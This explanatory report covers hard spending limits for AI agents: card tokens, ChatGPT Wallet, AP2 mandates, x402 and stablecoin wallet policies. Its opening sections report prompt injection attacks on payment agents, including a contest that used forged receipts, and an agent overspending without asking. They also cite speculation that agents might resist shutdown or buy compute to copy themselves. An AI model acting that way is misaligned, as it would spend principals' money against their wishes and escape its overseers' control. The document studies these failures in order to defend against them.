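# Programmable money and built-in spending limits for AI agents

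## What it means to build a spending limit into money

An AI agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions on someone's behalf. Agents search, fill in forms and call other programs, and a growing number can also make payments. An agent's principal is the person or organisation whose money it spends. A spending limit is any rule on how much the agent may pay, to whom, for what or when.

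A principal can set a spending limit by telling the agent to spend no more than 200 dollars, and only on groceries. The principal can also give the agent a means of payment that will not work outside the limit, such as a card number that the bank declines above 200 dollars or a digital wallet that pays only certain shops. A limit is hard if something outside the agent enforces it, so that payments that break it fail whatever the agent tries.

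Restricted forms of payment existed long before AI. Gift cards, food vouchers and company purchasing cards all limit what the holder can buy, and people have had decades to learn to work within those limits or get around them. Now the spender may be software, and some new forms of digital money can have the rules built in.

### Why an instruction is not enough

*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (Denton, 2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, describes how a Washington Post journalist's AI agent, OpenAI's Operator, spent $31 on a dozen eggs, including a $3 priority fee and a $3 tip. Its safeguards should have made it ask the journalist first, but it did not.

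An AI agent can overspend simply by mistake. Davidovic and Tourpe explain in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, that a language model samples its output from probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different actions on different runs. An agent that stayed within its budget in every test can therefore still exceed it in use. *Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets.

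Other people can also cause the failure. An agent that shops reads product pages, reviews and messages, and many of the people who wrote them want its principal's money. Some of this is ordinary salesmanship. Prompt injection is worse: someone plants text in what the agent reads, and the text makes it act against its principal's wishes, for instance because it takes a line on a web page for an order from its principal. Airre and Lijour, in *Stablecoins as the Monetary Substrate for AI Agents*, cite a security analysis that found 94.4% of leading agents vulnerable to it. (That is the share of agents with the weakness, which is not the same as the share of attacks that work.)

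Finally, the agent may have aims of its own. Denton notes that there may be good reason to expect some agents to resist being shut down, and that an agent with money could buy computing power to copy itself. This risk is more speculative than overpaying for eggs, but an instruction would help least here, because the agent would understand the limit and disregard it.

In each of these cases the agent's decision is wrong, so a limit that depends on that decision fails too. *Agent Contracts* (2026), which presents a formal framework for agents with fixed resources, describes limits stated in prompts as "best-effort" and contrasts them with hard enforcement, which needs no support from the model.

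*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a public contest, with a prize pool of $6,500, in which people tried to talk a payment agent at a simulated bank into making transfers its policy forbade. Uchibeke then replayed the 4,371 attacks against 14 models, both with the model alone and with a fixed check between the model's request and the transfer. Three of the contest's policy levels allowed payments to some recipients and forbade all others. On those levels, the models alone made 140 forbidden transfers in 76,842 trials, while with the check they made none in 69,297. The check still allowed most transfers, denying only 187 of the 25,640 it examined, and 25,370 payments went through.

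Uchibeke's own company makes the check, and zero failures is roughly what to expect from correctly configured code that compares a recipient with a list. The result for the models alone is more informative: they failed in fewer than one trial in 500. But half of those failures came from 2 of the 790 contest sessions behind these trials, and one family of attacks, built on forged receipts, accounted for a large share. A low average failure rate is weak protection because an attacker who finds an approach that works will keep using it.

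### The path of a payment

Davidovic and Tourpe divide an agent's payment into three layers. In the first, the agent turns a goal into a proposed purchase. In the second, fixed rules determine whether the purchase may go ahead. The third, settlement, moves the money without reinterpreting the instruction. They want to keep uncertain reasoning in the first layer, because a mistake there does little harm until a payment makes it irreversible.

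Suppose the agent is buying groceries and has picked a shop, filled a basket and asked to pay. The software around the model can already apply a spending rule at this point, as Uchibeke's check did. The wallet comes next. It is the program or account that holds the means of payment, which may be a card token or stablecoins. A card token is a substitute card number that the issuer can restrict to one agent, merchant, amount or period, so the agent never handles the real card details. Stablecoins are privately issued digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Airre and Lijour put the total value of stablecoins at more than 305 billion dollars.

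If the agent pays by card, the shop's bank sends a request across the card network to the issuer, the company that provided the card. Zmuda's *Seeing like a network*, an engineering article from the card-issuing company Increase, gives an example request with an amount of 145.50 in US dollars, an identifier for the merchant, the name of a Safeway store and the number 5411. The issuer's customer has about four seconds to approve or decline the request.

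The number 5411 is the merchant category code for grocery stores. Visa describes these codes as four-digit numbers for the type of goods or services a merchant provides. Card controls rely mainly on them to distinguish a supermarket from a casino, but they are crude. Card networks designed them in the 1970s to set fees, and each code describes the seller's main business, so a cart of food and a flat-screen television from the same big-box store produce the same code. Zmuda also says that when electric-car charging appeared without its own code, some banks classified chargers as utilities, and company fuel cards began to decline legitimate payments.

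Card systems can carry a list of the items bought, which is useful for an audit but arrives too late to block a purchase. Mastercard's *Level 2 and 3 Data* sorts transaction data into three levels, and only the third includes line items. According to J.P. Morgan's *Level 2 and Level 3 data*, the card brand receives this third level at settlement, after the issuer has approved the payment, and Visa and Mastercard accept line items only on eligible cards.

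Newer protocols for agents could have closed this gap, but they mostly leave it open. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, uses mandates, which are signed digital records of what the principal authorised. One mandate covers the items and goes to the merchant, and another authorises the payment and goes to the payment side. Under agent-intent's *Verifiable Intent*, a specification that Mastercard promotes, software enforces the amount, payee and merchant at the moment of payment, but the product's name, brand, colour and size are only informational. This is partly for privacy. Mastercard wants each party to receive only the minimum it needs, and a bank would have to know about the wine to refuse it.

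A stablecoin payment takes a different route, with no card issuer in the middle. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, finds spending authority enforced in the contract that the agent calls (a program stored on the blockchain), in an allowance on the token, or in the wallet. The information is just as thin. In Airre and Lijour's formal model a transaction consists of a sender, a recipient, an amount and a time. A cap over a period then requires that

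payments already made in the period + this payment ≤ the cap.

Without the running total, an agent could make any number of payments as long as each one was within the limit. The model does not represent what the money bought, so Airre and Lijour add a separate verifier that compares the payment with an outside document such as an invoice.

| Where the rule sits | Who usually controls it | What information is available there |
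|---|---|---|
| Agent software | The principal or the agent's developer | The basket, the price and the principal's instructions |
| Wallet | The principal, through a wallet provider | Payee, amount, time and running total |
| Card issuer or network | A bank or card company | Amount, time, seller's name and category code; items late or never |
| The token of money | Whoever wrote its rules | Paying and receiving addresses, amount, date |
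| Seller | The shop | The full basket, but often not the principal's wishes |

In the table, the agent's software and the seller have the most information about the item, but a principal also has the most reason to doubt them, because the agent may have gone wrong and the seller profits from the sale. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) recommends placing caps, approved payees and time windows as close to the wallet as possible, where they hold even if the agent's software misbehaves. It leaves judgements about whether a purchase makes sense to separate checks that can escalate to a person.

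### Programmable payments and programmable money

Writers on digital money use "programmable" for several arrangements that differ in where the spending rule is stored. The definitions here follow the Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Purpose Bound Money (PBM) Technical Whitepaper*, first published in June 2023.

A programmable payment is a payment of ordinary money that software triggers automatically when set conditions are met. A standing order is an example, and the whitepaper also includes daily spending limits in this category. The rule is part of software connected to the account, and the money itself is unchanged.

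Each unit of programmable money carries rules on where, when or for what its holder can spend it. The whitepaper takes this idea from *What is programmable money?* (Lee, 2021), a Federal Reserve research note. Banks have long attached software to accounts, so Lee sees the novelty as a guarantee that the value and its programming form one inseparable product. A bank can withdraw an automated payment service and leave the balance intact, whereas a bitcoin does not exist without a script that governs how its owner can spend it.

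Purpose-bound money is ordinary digital money locked in a wrapper that releases it only to permitted recipients. The money inside might be a stablecoin, a bank deposit in token form or a central bank digital currency (CBDC), which is a direct claim on a central bank. The Federal Reserve's *Money and Payments* points out that the balance in a bank account or payment app is instead a claim on a private company.

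Take 200 dollars for groceries, given to an agent in each form.

- **As a programmable payment**, the 200 dollars stay in the principal's bank account. The agent gets a card token with a cap of 200 dollars that works only at sellers with the grocery code. The grocer receives ordinary dollars. The principal can raise the cap tomorrow, or withdraw the cash and spend it on anything.
- **As programmable money**, the agent gets 200 digital dollars that can move only to grocers. The grocer who accepts them now holds dollars with the same rule inside. They may do for paying another grocer but not for paying an electrician, so the grocer has a reason to want more than 200 of them for 200 dollars' worth of food. Changing the rule means reprogramming every unit in circulation.
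- **As purpose-bound money**, the agent gets 200 dollars in a wrapper that opens only for listed grocers. When it pays one, the wrapper releases plain dollars, which the grocer can spend anywhere. Whoever created the wrapper can add or remove shops.

The three forms would work almost identically for the agent. In each, a payment to an electronics shop fails, but a payment for a television at a supermarket goes through. The form matters to the people around the agent because it determines whether the restriction still applies once the grocer has the money, and who can lift it.

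Lee and Martin (2026), in *Programming Money Without Programmable Money*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, think the usual distinction between programmable money and programmable payments is "blurry at best". If programmable money is any money programmed to behave in a certain way, then even an uncontroversial direct debit qualifies. They instead propose two tests, which are whether the holder can pass the restricted claim to someone else and whether using it as intended gives the seller ordinary money. A claim that can circulate but never turns into ordinary money is pure programmable money, while one that turns into ordinary money but that the holder cannot pass on is a pure programmable payment. A gift card passes both tests and can serve as either.

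These tests seem more useful than the labels because they identify what central banks fear. Lee and Martin describe good money as money that people accept with no questions asked, and a dollar fails that standard if a shopkeeper must first check what it can buy. By the same tests, Singapore's wrapped money is a programmable payment when only the first holder can use it, and closer to a gift card when holders can pass it on. Most limits on AI agents are also programmable payments, so objections to programmable money may not apply to a shopping agent's card.

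### What to ask of a limit

How much a hard limit protects a principal depends partly on what the limit checks. "Only groceries" may in practice mean "only sellers with code 5411" or "only these forty wallet addresses", and much of the trouble arises because such checks don't exactly match the stated purpose.

Spending limits also differ in who sets them and who can change them. A principal who caps an agent's card is restricting their own tool. Denton suggests that public authorities could also require registration of agents' wallets, cap their value or restrict their purposes, and prepare powers to cut agents off from payments in high-risk situations. The mechanism could be nearly identical, but these limits would bind the principal too. If the agent itself can raise a cap, the cap is only an instruction that the agent may or may not follow.

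A spending limit may still allow payments the principal does not want, and spenders may be able to get around it. One level of Uchibeke's contest allowed payments to a single approved recipient, with caps and audit codes. Of the 1,293 attack prompts written for that level, 809 led all 14 models to request a payment, and the money went to the approved recipient. Uchibeke does not count these as defeats, because the policy permitted documented transfers to that recipient. But contestants had written the prompts to get money out of the bank, and checking the payee could not establish whether the principal wanted to pay. A spender can get around a limit by using a second, unrestricted account. A limit can also be bypassed unintentionally because money is fungible, meaning that one unit is as good as any other. For example, if a household that would have spent 200 dollars on food anyway receives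 200 dollars that can buy only food, it can spend 200 dollars of its own money on something else.

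## ChatGPT Wallet and card tokens limited to one purchase

Millions of online sellers already accept cards, so a restricted card number is a quick way to let a shopping agent spend money up to a hard limit. OpenAI adopted this approach on 13 November 2026, when it launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The wallet is for the company's "dots", which Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) describes as always-on AI agents.

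ChatGPT Wallet was OpenAI's second attempt to let people buy through ChatGPT. The first, Instant Checkout, launched at the end of September 2025 and let users pay inside the chat. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that OpenAI quickly moved away from it and by March 2026 had redesigned how users find and compare products. With the new wallet, the user buys directly from the seller, and the agent pays with a card number that works at the seller's existing checkout.

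### A purchase step by step

Suppose a user with a card already in the wallet asks a dot to order running shoes. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the stages of such a purchase.

1. The agent finds the shoes and prepares the order.
2. The user reviews the items, the total and the card that will pay.
3. The user approves with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan, which creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.
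4. The card network issues a card token with its own security code and expiry date.
5. The seller charges the token, and the charge lands on the real card.

Neither the agent nor the seller receives the real card details. If a prompt injection tricks the agent into revealing the payment details it holds, or the seller's records leak, only the token is exposed.

The order of the third and fourth steps, rather than the hiding of the card number, is what limits spending. No token exists until the user approves the purchase, so an agent that decides on its own to buy a television has nothing to pay with. It also can't approve the purchase itself, because it can't supply the user's fingerprint.

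The wallet opened to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States aged 18 or over with eligible US-issued cards. On 4 December, Apetrei (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* that it was reaching subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan who have access to dots and hold a consumer or small-business card issued by American Express. Users keep their card's rewards and its protections for eligible disputes, such as those over a defective item.

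Sellers do not need a new checkout for these tokens, but they may still turn the agent away after the user has given the required approval. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, writes that many retailers designed their defences to stop automated buying and must now tell wanted bots from unwanted ones. OpenAI asks them to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from bots. Some sellers refuse agents on purpose. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that Amazon blocked Meta's shopping assistant almost immediately, and that United Airlines announced restrictions on agents in the week of the launch.

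### What a token can restrict

Card networks have issued substitute card numbers for years, for example for contactless payments by phone. On 29 April 2025 Mastercard (2025) announced a version for agents, the Agentic Token, as part of its Mastercard Agent Pay programme. An agent must register with the programme and pass verification before it can pay, and both the shop and the card's issuer can recognise that an agent made the payment. Fourez and Haymond (2025), both Mastercard executives, add in *Making agentic AI commerce a reality with embedded, trusted payments* that the agent acts within permissions and limits the cardholder defines. Each transaction is also tied to a specific authorised interaction, they write, so the cardholder can tell which agent bought what from where. They do not list which limits a cardholder can choose. On OpenAI's platform, these tokens first worked in Instant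 Checkout.

Visa announced its equivalent, Visa Intelligent Commerce, in the same week of April 2025. Cardholders set spending limits and conditions, and Visa enforces them using purchase information sent by the agent.

Stripe, which processes payments for online sellers, calls its version the Shared Payment Token. According to Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken*, each token must have seller details, a currency and a maximum amount, and can have an expiry time. The sample token allows a seller to take up to 1,000 cents and expires one day after it is created. Stripe checks these limits when the seller tries to charge. Lago, whose billing software collects payments with the tokens, does not validate them in advance and relies on Stripe to reject charges that break the limits.

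The limits on a Shared Payment Token mostly protect the buyer from the seller. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* has the agent set the maximum to match the total of the order. A shop that receives a token for 85 dollars cannot charge 850. But an agent that has picked the wrong shoes will create a token for exactly the price of the wrong shoes, and every check will pass. (Stripe uses "agent" for the whole shopping application, so ordinary code around the model may be what sets the number.)

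Hill explains in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that an agent using Stripe's consumer wallet, Link, sends a spend request, which the user approves on the web or in an app before Link releases either a Shared Payment Token or a one-time card. Link can restrict both by amount, currency and merchant. The one-time card has the advantage of working with the payment methods sellers use today. The weak point is the request, because the agent supplies the explanation that the user reads. If the agent has misread a product page, it may repeat the mistake in that explanation.

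Companies can already let agents buy things without approving each purchase. In August 2026 Mercury, a financial platform for businesses, launched Agent Cards, virtual cards that a person creates and an agent then uses alone. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) reports that the company using the cards controls the budget, the eligible merchants and the spending categories. A payment outside those rules fails automatically, and the agent cannot raise its own limit. Mercury's chief executive, Immad Akhund, said that customers had already been giving its ordinary virtual cards to agents. Ramp, another company-card provider, issues restricted cards for agents through a partnership with Visa, and Stripe sells the components to businesses that want to build their own. These cards closely resemble the purchasing cards that employers have long given to staff.

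| Instrument | What it can restrict | Who sets the limit | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Wallet | A single purchase that the user has reviewed | The user, by approving | The wallet, before a token exists; then the network and issuer |
| Mastercard Agentic Token | Which agent may pay, and limits the cardholder defines | The cardholder | Mastercard and the card's issuer |
| Visa's agent tokens | Spending limits and conditions | The cardholder | Visa and the card's issuer |
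| Stripe Shared Payment Token | Seller, currency, maximum amount, expiry | The shopping application | Stripe |
| One-time card from Link | Amount, currency, merchant | The agent proposes, the user approves | Stripe's card-issuing system |
| Mercury Agent Card | Budget, merchants, categories | The company | Mercury |

In most of these cases, only a person can check whether the item is the right one. American Express is working on an automatic check called Cart Context, which would use details of the shopping cart to help decide whether to authorise a payment. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes the service as part of the company's developer kit for agents. The technical specification was still under development when American Express published the first parts of the kit in April 2026. If Cart Context works as planned, a card issuer could see that the cart contains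 a television before approving the charge, which ordinary card requests do not allow.

### What a signed mandate proves

A shop that receives an order from an agent cannot easily tell whether anyone wanted it. AP2 addresses this with digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can verify. Any change to the signed text makes the signature invalid. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards.

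In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the seller first signs the finished order. The agent then prepares a Checkout Mandate for the seller and a Payment Mandate for the payment side. Both contain a hash (a short code computed from the contents) of the seller's signed order, so neither mandate will pass verification with a different order. The user sees the order on what AP2 calls a trusted surface and signs both mandates there.

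The specification treats the agent as "a potential attacker", so the trusted surface, the screen on which the user consents, must run on ordinary, predictable code rather than a language model. This is stronger than a request in the agent's own words, because if the agent showed the user one order and sent the seller another, the resulting mandate would not match.

After the user signs, the company that holds the card details verifies the Payment Mandate and releases a means of payment. The seller verifies the Checkout Mandate and completes the sale. (An earlier version of AP2 had a single Cart Mandate for this case, which the seller generated and the user signed.)

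AP2 also covers purchases made while the user is away. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage, for no more than 1,000 dollars, as soon as they go on sale. The agent first restates the request as it has interpreted it. The user confirms with a biometric or similar check and signs "open" mandates, which list the conditions and contain the agent's public key so that no other agent can use them. When tickets appear, the agent fills in a specific order and signs "closed" mandates with its own key. The seller checks the order against the user's purchase conditions, and the payment side checks it against the payment conditions, such as the budget.

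The price and the number of tickets are easy to check. "Close to the main stage" is harder, because anyone who adds a new type of condition to AP2 must also supply an algorithm that evaluates it. A list of seating blocks might work for a concert, but it is difficult to imagine an algorithm that evaluates whether a hotel has a nice atmosphere. If a seller is unsure what the user wants, for instance because the request does not name a specific product, AP2 lets the seller bring the user back to confirm.

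An agent could also use one open mandate for several orders, each within its conditions. AP2 forbids an agent to present the mandates again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt, and recommends the shortest expiry time that still allows the task. But the first rule is addressed to the agent, so unless a verifier also tracks which mandates the agent has used, the rule relies on the agent's compliance, which hard limits are supposed to make unnecessary.

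A user's signature on a closed mandate proves that someone with the user's key approved that exact order. An agent's signature, together with the user's open mandate, proves that the agent the user chose placed the order, and the verifiers can confirm that the order met the listed conditions. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what the user and the other parties saw, but AP2 does not specify how to decide the dispute.

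### Authorised, delivered and wrong

Mandates and tokens both establish that an agent had permission to pay. Shlomit Wagman of the Harvard Kennedy School argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) that this doesn't address the most characteristic failure of agents, which is using bad judgement within the permission they have.

In Wagman's example, an agent has $5,000 to book a family holiday. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The family has authorised every payment, and every seller delivers what the agent ordered. A bank looking for fraud would find none, and a complaint about a defective product would fail because nothing was defective.

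ChatGPT Wallet prevents some mistaken purchases because the user reviews each purchase, but this works best for errors the user can see in the items and the total. A parent who reads the dates on the flight booking before approving it will probably notice the wrong weekend. The approval screen may not show the hotel's distance from the beach, however, and a missing baggage allowance is easy to overlook unless the screen lists it as missing.

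Approving a purchase can also weaken the user's position in a later dispute. A user who approves the flights with a fingerprint helps create a record that they wanted those flights. This record protects the seller from false complaints, but it could also make an honest complaint harder to win.

Wagman objects to the safeguard for a different reason, calling an agent that needs approval for every purchase "a faster checkout button, not an agent", and argues that the safeguard will not last and should not. This seems too strong for a family holiday, where searching and comparing take hours and approving three bookings takes seconds, so the agent still saves most of the work. The objection is much stronger for frequent, small or urgent purchases. Concert tickets may sell out before the user looks at the phone, and a person who approves twenty small orders a day is likely to stop reading them.

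OpenAI also sees approval of each purchase as a first stage. In the launch announcement, which Steele quotes, the company said it expects users to be able "to delegate purchases entirely to their agent" over time, by setting parameters such as spending limits, purchase categories or time periods. Users would approve such purchases in advance, with biometric checks and clear records of authorisation. Hill describes a similar plan for Link, where people would set spending limits and choose when an agent can act without asking. Neither company gives a date for these changes.

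Consumers would then have roughly what Mercury already offers to companies. These limits would reduce the damage that a confused or manipulated agent could do, but they would not have saved the holiday, because all of those bookings would have met a cap of 5,000 dollars, a restriction to travel and a deadline. Experiments with real money have begun to test how often agents make such mistakes.

Wagman proposes mandates that record more of what the user wants, including acceptable trade-offs and when the agent must ask, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". That rule looks more practical than a general instruction to choose well. Airlines already label fares as refundable or not, so software outside the agent could check whether a purchase follows the rule, and the user would be interrupted only for purchases that are hard to undo. Other preferences, such as a hotel that suits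 small children, would still depend on the agent's judgement.

A detailed mandate would not reveal a conflict of interest either. If the company behind an agent earns fees or advertising money from sellers, it has a reason to steer purchases towards them, and the user may never notice. OpenAI is not taking a cut of wallet purchases at launch, but Wagman expects business models to change. Wagman wants enforceable standards for whose interests a shopping agent serves, similar to the duties financial regulation places on brokers and advisers.

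### Who pays for an agent's mistake

The loss from the holiday could fall on the family, if its request was ambiguous, or on the agent's developer, the airline, the booking platform or the company that handled the payment. Wagman says no rule currently decides which of them bears it. Existing dispute procedures may help in some cases, but they were not designed for a purchase that a user authorised and a seller fulfilled correctly.

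Wagman would settle the question in advance, for example by placing the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. The card industry set a precedent when chip cards arrived by making the party that had not adopted the technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave banks and shops a strong reason to upgrade. Under the same principle, the agent's developer might bear the loss from the wrong weekend, because it can have software compare the dates, and the airline might bear the loss from the missing bags, because it knows what its agent removed. Wagman doubts that the companies now writing the standards will agree on this, because each would prefer someone else to bear the loss.

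Fortune (2026) reported in April that American Express had announced protection against erroneous purchases by registered agents. *The next generation of commerce* limits this protection to US credit cards that American Express issues. The agent must use the company's developer kit and send a record of what the cardholder authenticated. If the purchase deviates from that record, the protection covers the full amount and other reasonable charges that result directly from the error. The cardholder must first start a return with the seller where possible.

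American Express may refuse a claim when the cardholder's wishes were subjective or impossible to verify, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. In the holiday example, the family would have a good claim for the flights if the record contained the right dates. They might have one for the hotel if they had asked for a ten-minute walk to the beach, but probably not if they had asked for a lovely place by the sea. A claim for the bags would depend on whether the family had mentioned them. American Express says it will provide this protection in the future, and has not yet published the full terms.

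## Stablecoin wallets with spending rules

Paying by card is impractical for an agent buying a one-cent weather forecast, because the card's fixed fee would be far more than the forecast's price. Newer blockchains settle a stablecoin transfer for a fraction of a cent. Visa expects stablecoins to suit small payments between programs and cards to suit purchases that agents make for people. But no card issuer can decline a stablecoin payment, so the principal depends on limits in the wallet.

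### How an x402 payment works

The most widely used standard for these payments is x402, which lets a website charge for a single request. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a status code that web engineers set aside in 1997 for online payments that never became routine. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare developed x402, which launched in May 2025. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* reports that the Linux Foundation now hosts the standard, with about 40 members including Stripe, Visa, Mastercard and Google.

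Coinbase and Cloudflare's *x402* describe roughly the following exchange, here for the one-cent forecast.

1. The agent's software requests the forecast from the weather service's server.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price, the stablecoin and blockchain it accepts, and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs a transfer of one cent to that address, and the software repeats the request with the signed transfer attached.
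4. The server checks the transfer, usually through a facilitator, a service that handles the blockchain for sellers.
5. The server prepares the forecast, and the facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain.
6. When the transfer has settled, the server sends the forecast.

The stablecoin is usually USDC, a dollar token issued by Circle. A sample payment in PayAI's documentation contains an amount, a single-use number and a validity period of 65 seconds. The facilitator usually pays the network fee, but it never holds the money and can only pass the signed transfer on to the named seller.

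Sellers can also ask the agent to authorise a maximum and then charge for what it used. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found little use of this option. The 11 addresses that advertised it on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, had earned $1,040.63 in total.

### Why the limit has to come first

Stablecoin transfers are final once the blockchain confirms them, so a buyer whose order never arrives can't ask a bank to reverse the payment, as a cardholder can. Eco notes that these transfers have no chargeback, no dispute window of 60 to 180 days and no card network that takes claims. The seller can choose to return the money, and some issuers can freeze coins, but neither gives the buyer a right to a refund. Spark's *Dispute Resolution Without Chargebacks* quotes Shopify's policy: "Your customers can't open disputes on orders paid for using USDC."

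With x402, the agent also pays before it sees what it has bought. *SoK* points out that a settled transfer proves only that the buyer paid, so the payment is valid even if the seller delivers an empty file. Escrow can make payment depend on delivery, but ordinary x402 payments do not include it.

The principal therefore has to prevent a bad payment before it settles. The simplest way is to keep little money in the agent's wallet. Will Papper of Cloudflare argues in *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* that an agent responsible for 10 dollars is less of a worry than one responsible for 1,000, and that 10 dollars is enough to try many services that cost a few cents each. But a small balance limits losses only if someone controls the refills. If the wallet automatically takes another 10 dollars from the main account whenever it runs low, the agent can spend everything in the main account.

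### Four ways to enforce a rule

With a **token allowance**, the principal keeps the money in their own wallet and authorises the agent's address to take up to a set amount, say 10 dollars. The stablecoin's contract rejects any attempt to take more. A basic allowance restricts who can spend and how much, but not whom the agent pays. A standard x402 payment comes out of the wallet that signs it, so with x402 an allowance is mainly useful for refilling the agent's own wallet up to a set limit.

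A smart-contract account is a program that holds money and applies its own rules before it pays. With an ordinary blockchain account, anyone who has the secret key can spend all the money in it. Under the ERC-4337 standard, the agent signs a requested operation, and a service called a bundler sends it to a shared contract called the entry point, which runs the account's checking code. That code can examine the signature, the payee, the amount and stored records. If it rejects the operation, the payment does not happen.

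In an x402 payment, the facilitator normally submits a signed transfer rather than an ERC-4337 operation. Software for x402 can accept signatures from smart-contract wallets, as the Docs.rs entry for one code library shows, but a principal should check that the account applies its whole policy to those signatures too.

**Limited keys.** A smart-contract account can accept several keys with different powers. The principal might keep the owner's key and give the agent one that works for a day and can be used to pay only two services. A thief who steals the agent's key can then do much less damage. Kite, one of the systems *SoK* covers, ties the authority to pay to a particular user, agent and session. Limiting the agent's key doesn't help if the agent can also access the owner's key.

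**Rules held by the wallet provider.** The agent can instead ask a wallet provider to make each payment. The provider's server checks the request against the principal's settings, then signs the transfer or refuses. Fireblocks, for example, signs x402 payments for agents and offers controls on their spending. The blockchain shows an ordinary signed transfer and does not record the rule that allowed it.

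These methods differ in which rules they can enforce. *SoK* distinguishes rules about which functions an agent may call, rules about a single transaction, and rules that also depend on context or history. Token allowances mostly limit transactions. Smart-contract accounts can also enforce rate limits and cumulative caps, and a company's server can apply almost any rule a programmer can write.

### One policy and three payments

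Suppose a principal lets a research agent spend up to 10 dollars a day on weather data and maps until the end of the year. In plain pseudocode, the policy might be:

```
daily_cap      = 10.00
allowed_payees = [weather_address, map_address]
expires        = end of 31 December

at midnight:
    spent_today = 0

for each payment request (payee, amount, time):
    if time is after expires:                  refuse
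    if payee is not in allowed_payees:         refuse
    if spent_today + amount > daily_cap:       refuse
    spent_today = spent_today + amount
    sign the payment
```

On the afternoon of 10 December, the agent has already spent $9.20 and makes three more requests.

- It asks to pay the map service 50 cents. The policy has not expired, the payee is on the list and the new total would be $9.70, so the wallet pays.
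- It asks to pay 2 cents to a news archive. The budget would cover it, but the archive is not on the list, so the wallet refuses.
- It asks to pay the weather service 40 cents. The payee is allowed, but the total would reach $10.10, so the wallet refuses.

The approved list contains blockchain addresses rather than company names. *SoK* warns that attackers can set up counterfeit services and lookalike domains. A principal who copies an address from a fake weather site has therefore approved payments to the attacker.

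The daily cap would also let the agent spend 10 dollars just before midnight and another 10 just after. A cap on spending in any 24-hour period would prevent this, but the wallet would have to record the time of each payment instead of keeping one total.

### A contract or a company's server

The same policy could run in a smart-contract account or on a wallet provider's server. In a contract, whoever holds the owner's key can usually change the rules, as can anyone the contract allows to replace its code. On a server, the principal changes the rules through the provider, but the provider can also change them, as can an intruder who gains control of its systems.

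Spending limits that are easy to change can be useful. Under Cloudflare's plan, an employee whose agent reaches its limit can ask an authorised person to raise the limit or approve a one-time addition. A principal could build a similar procedure into a smart contract, but would have to design it beforehand and protect the key that controls it.

Anyone can inspect a contract on a public blockchain, so the principal can have an expert check what it does. But a seller who learns from it that an agent has 10 dollars left may set its price accordingly. The payments are also public, and *SoK* notes that their timing and recipients may reveal how a business works. A provider that enforces the rules on its own server can keep them private from sellers, but the principal generally sees only a settings page and has to trust that the server applies those settings.

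Mistakes are hard to undo whether a contract or a provider enforces the spending rules. Gong lists faulty code and poor key management among the risks that remain when contracts automate finance. If a bug in a contract's check lets a wrong payment through, that payment is final. A payment that a provider wrongly signs is also final, though the principal can seek compensation from the company, depending on its terms. If the provider's server fails, the agent may be unable to pay. Contracts don't entirely remove this dependence on outside services, since bundlers and facilitators can also fail.

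For an agent that spends a few dollars a day, spending rules on a provider's server seem good enough, and they are easier to correct than rules in a smart contract. A contract makes more sense for large balances, where the main worry is that someone at the provider or an intruder could remove the limit and empty the wallet.

### When permitted payments add up

Cloudflare announced Cloudflare Wallets on 4 August 2026. The owner holds money in an Account Wallet and creates Virtual Wallets for agents, each with an allowance, a list of approved sellers and a maximum transaction size. Papper gives the example of a company that allows every employee 100 dollars a week for AI services. Fortune (2026) reported that the guardrails are optional.

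At launch, users could only claim a name for their wallet. Grigera Naón (2026) reported on 30 September, in *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents*, that Cloudflare's system for charging agents, the Monetization Gateway, was in a closed test with eligible buyers and sellers in the United States. Cloudflare plans to make the gateway widely available by early 2027.

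InfoQ criticises the wallets because each control compares the current payment with a fixed limit, and none can express a relationship between payments. This is slightly overstated, since the allowance tracks how much the agent has already spent, although it records only the total.

Suppose an agent has an allowance of $100 a week, a maximum of $1 per payment and a list of 40 approved data sellers. The agent is asked for rainfall figures and buys nearly the same data from 30 of them at 90 cents each. Every payment is within the limits, but the principal has spent $27 on data that should have cost 90 cents.

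*SoK* describes the general problem as sequences of valid transactions that exceed the intended limits through repetition, fragmentation or timing. An agent can do this by accident. If a payment is slow to confirm, the agent may conclude that it failed and sign a new one. The one-time number prevents anyone from using the same signed transfer twice, but the new transfer has a new number, so the agent pays twice. Several agents can also each stay within their own limits but together spend more than the principal wanted.

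Wallets can catch some of these sequences if they remember more about past payments.

| Rule | What the wallet must remember | What the rule can catch | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly cap for each seller | Total paid to each address | One seller taking most of the budget | Blocks heavy use of a good service |
| Maximum number of payments per hour | Times of recent payments | Loops and repeated retries | Slows down urgent work |
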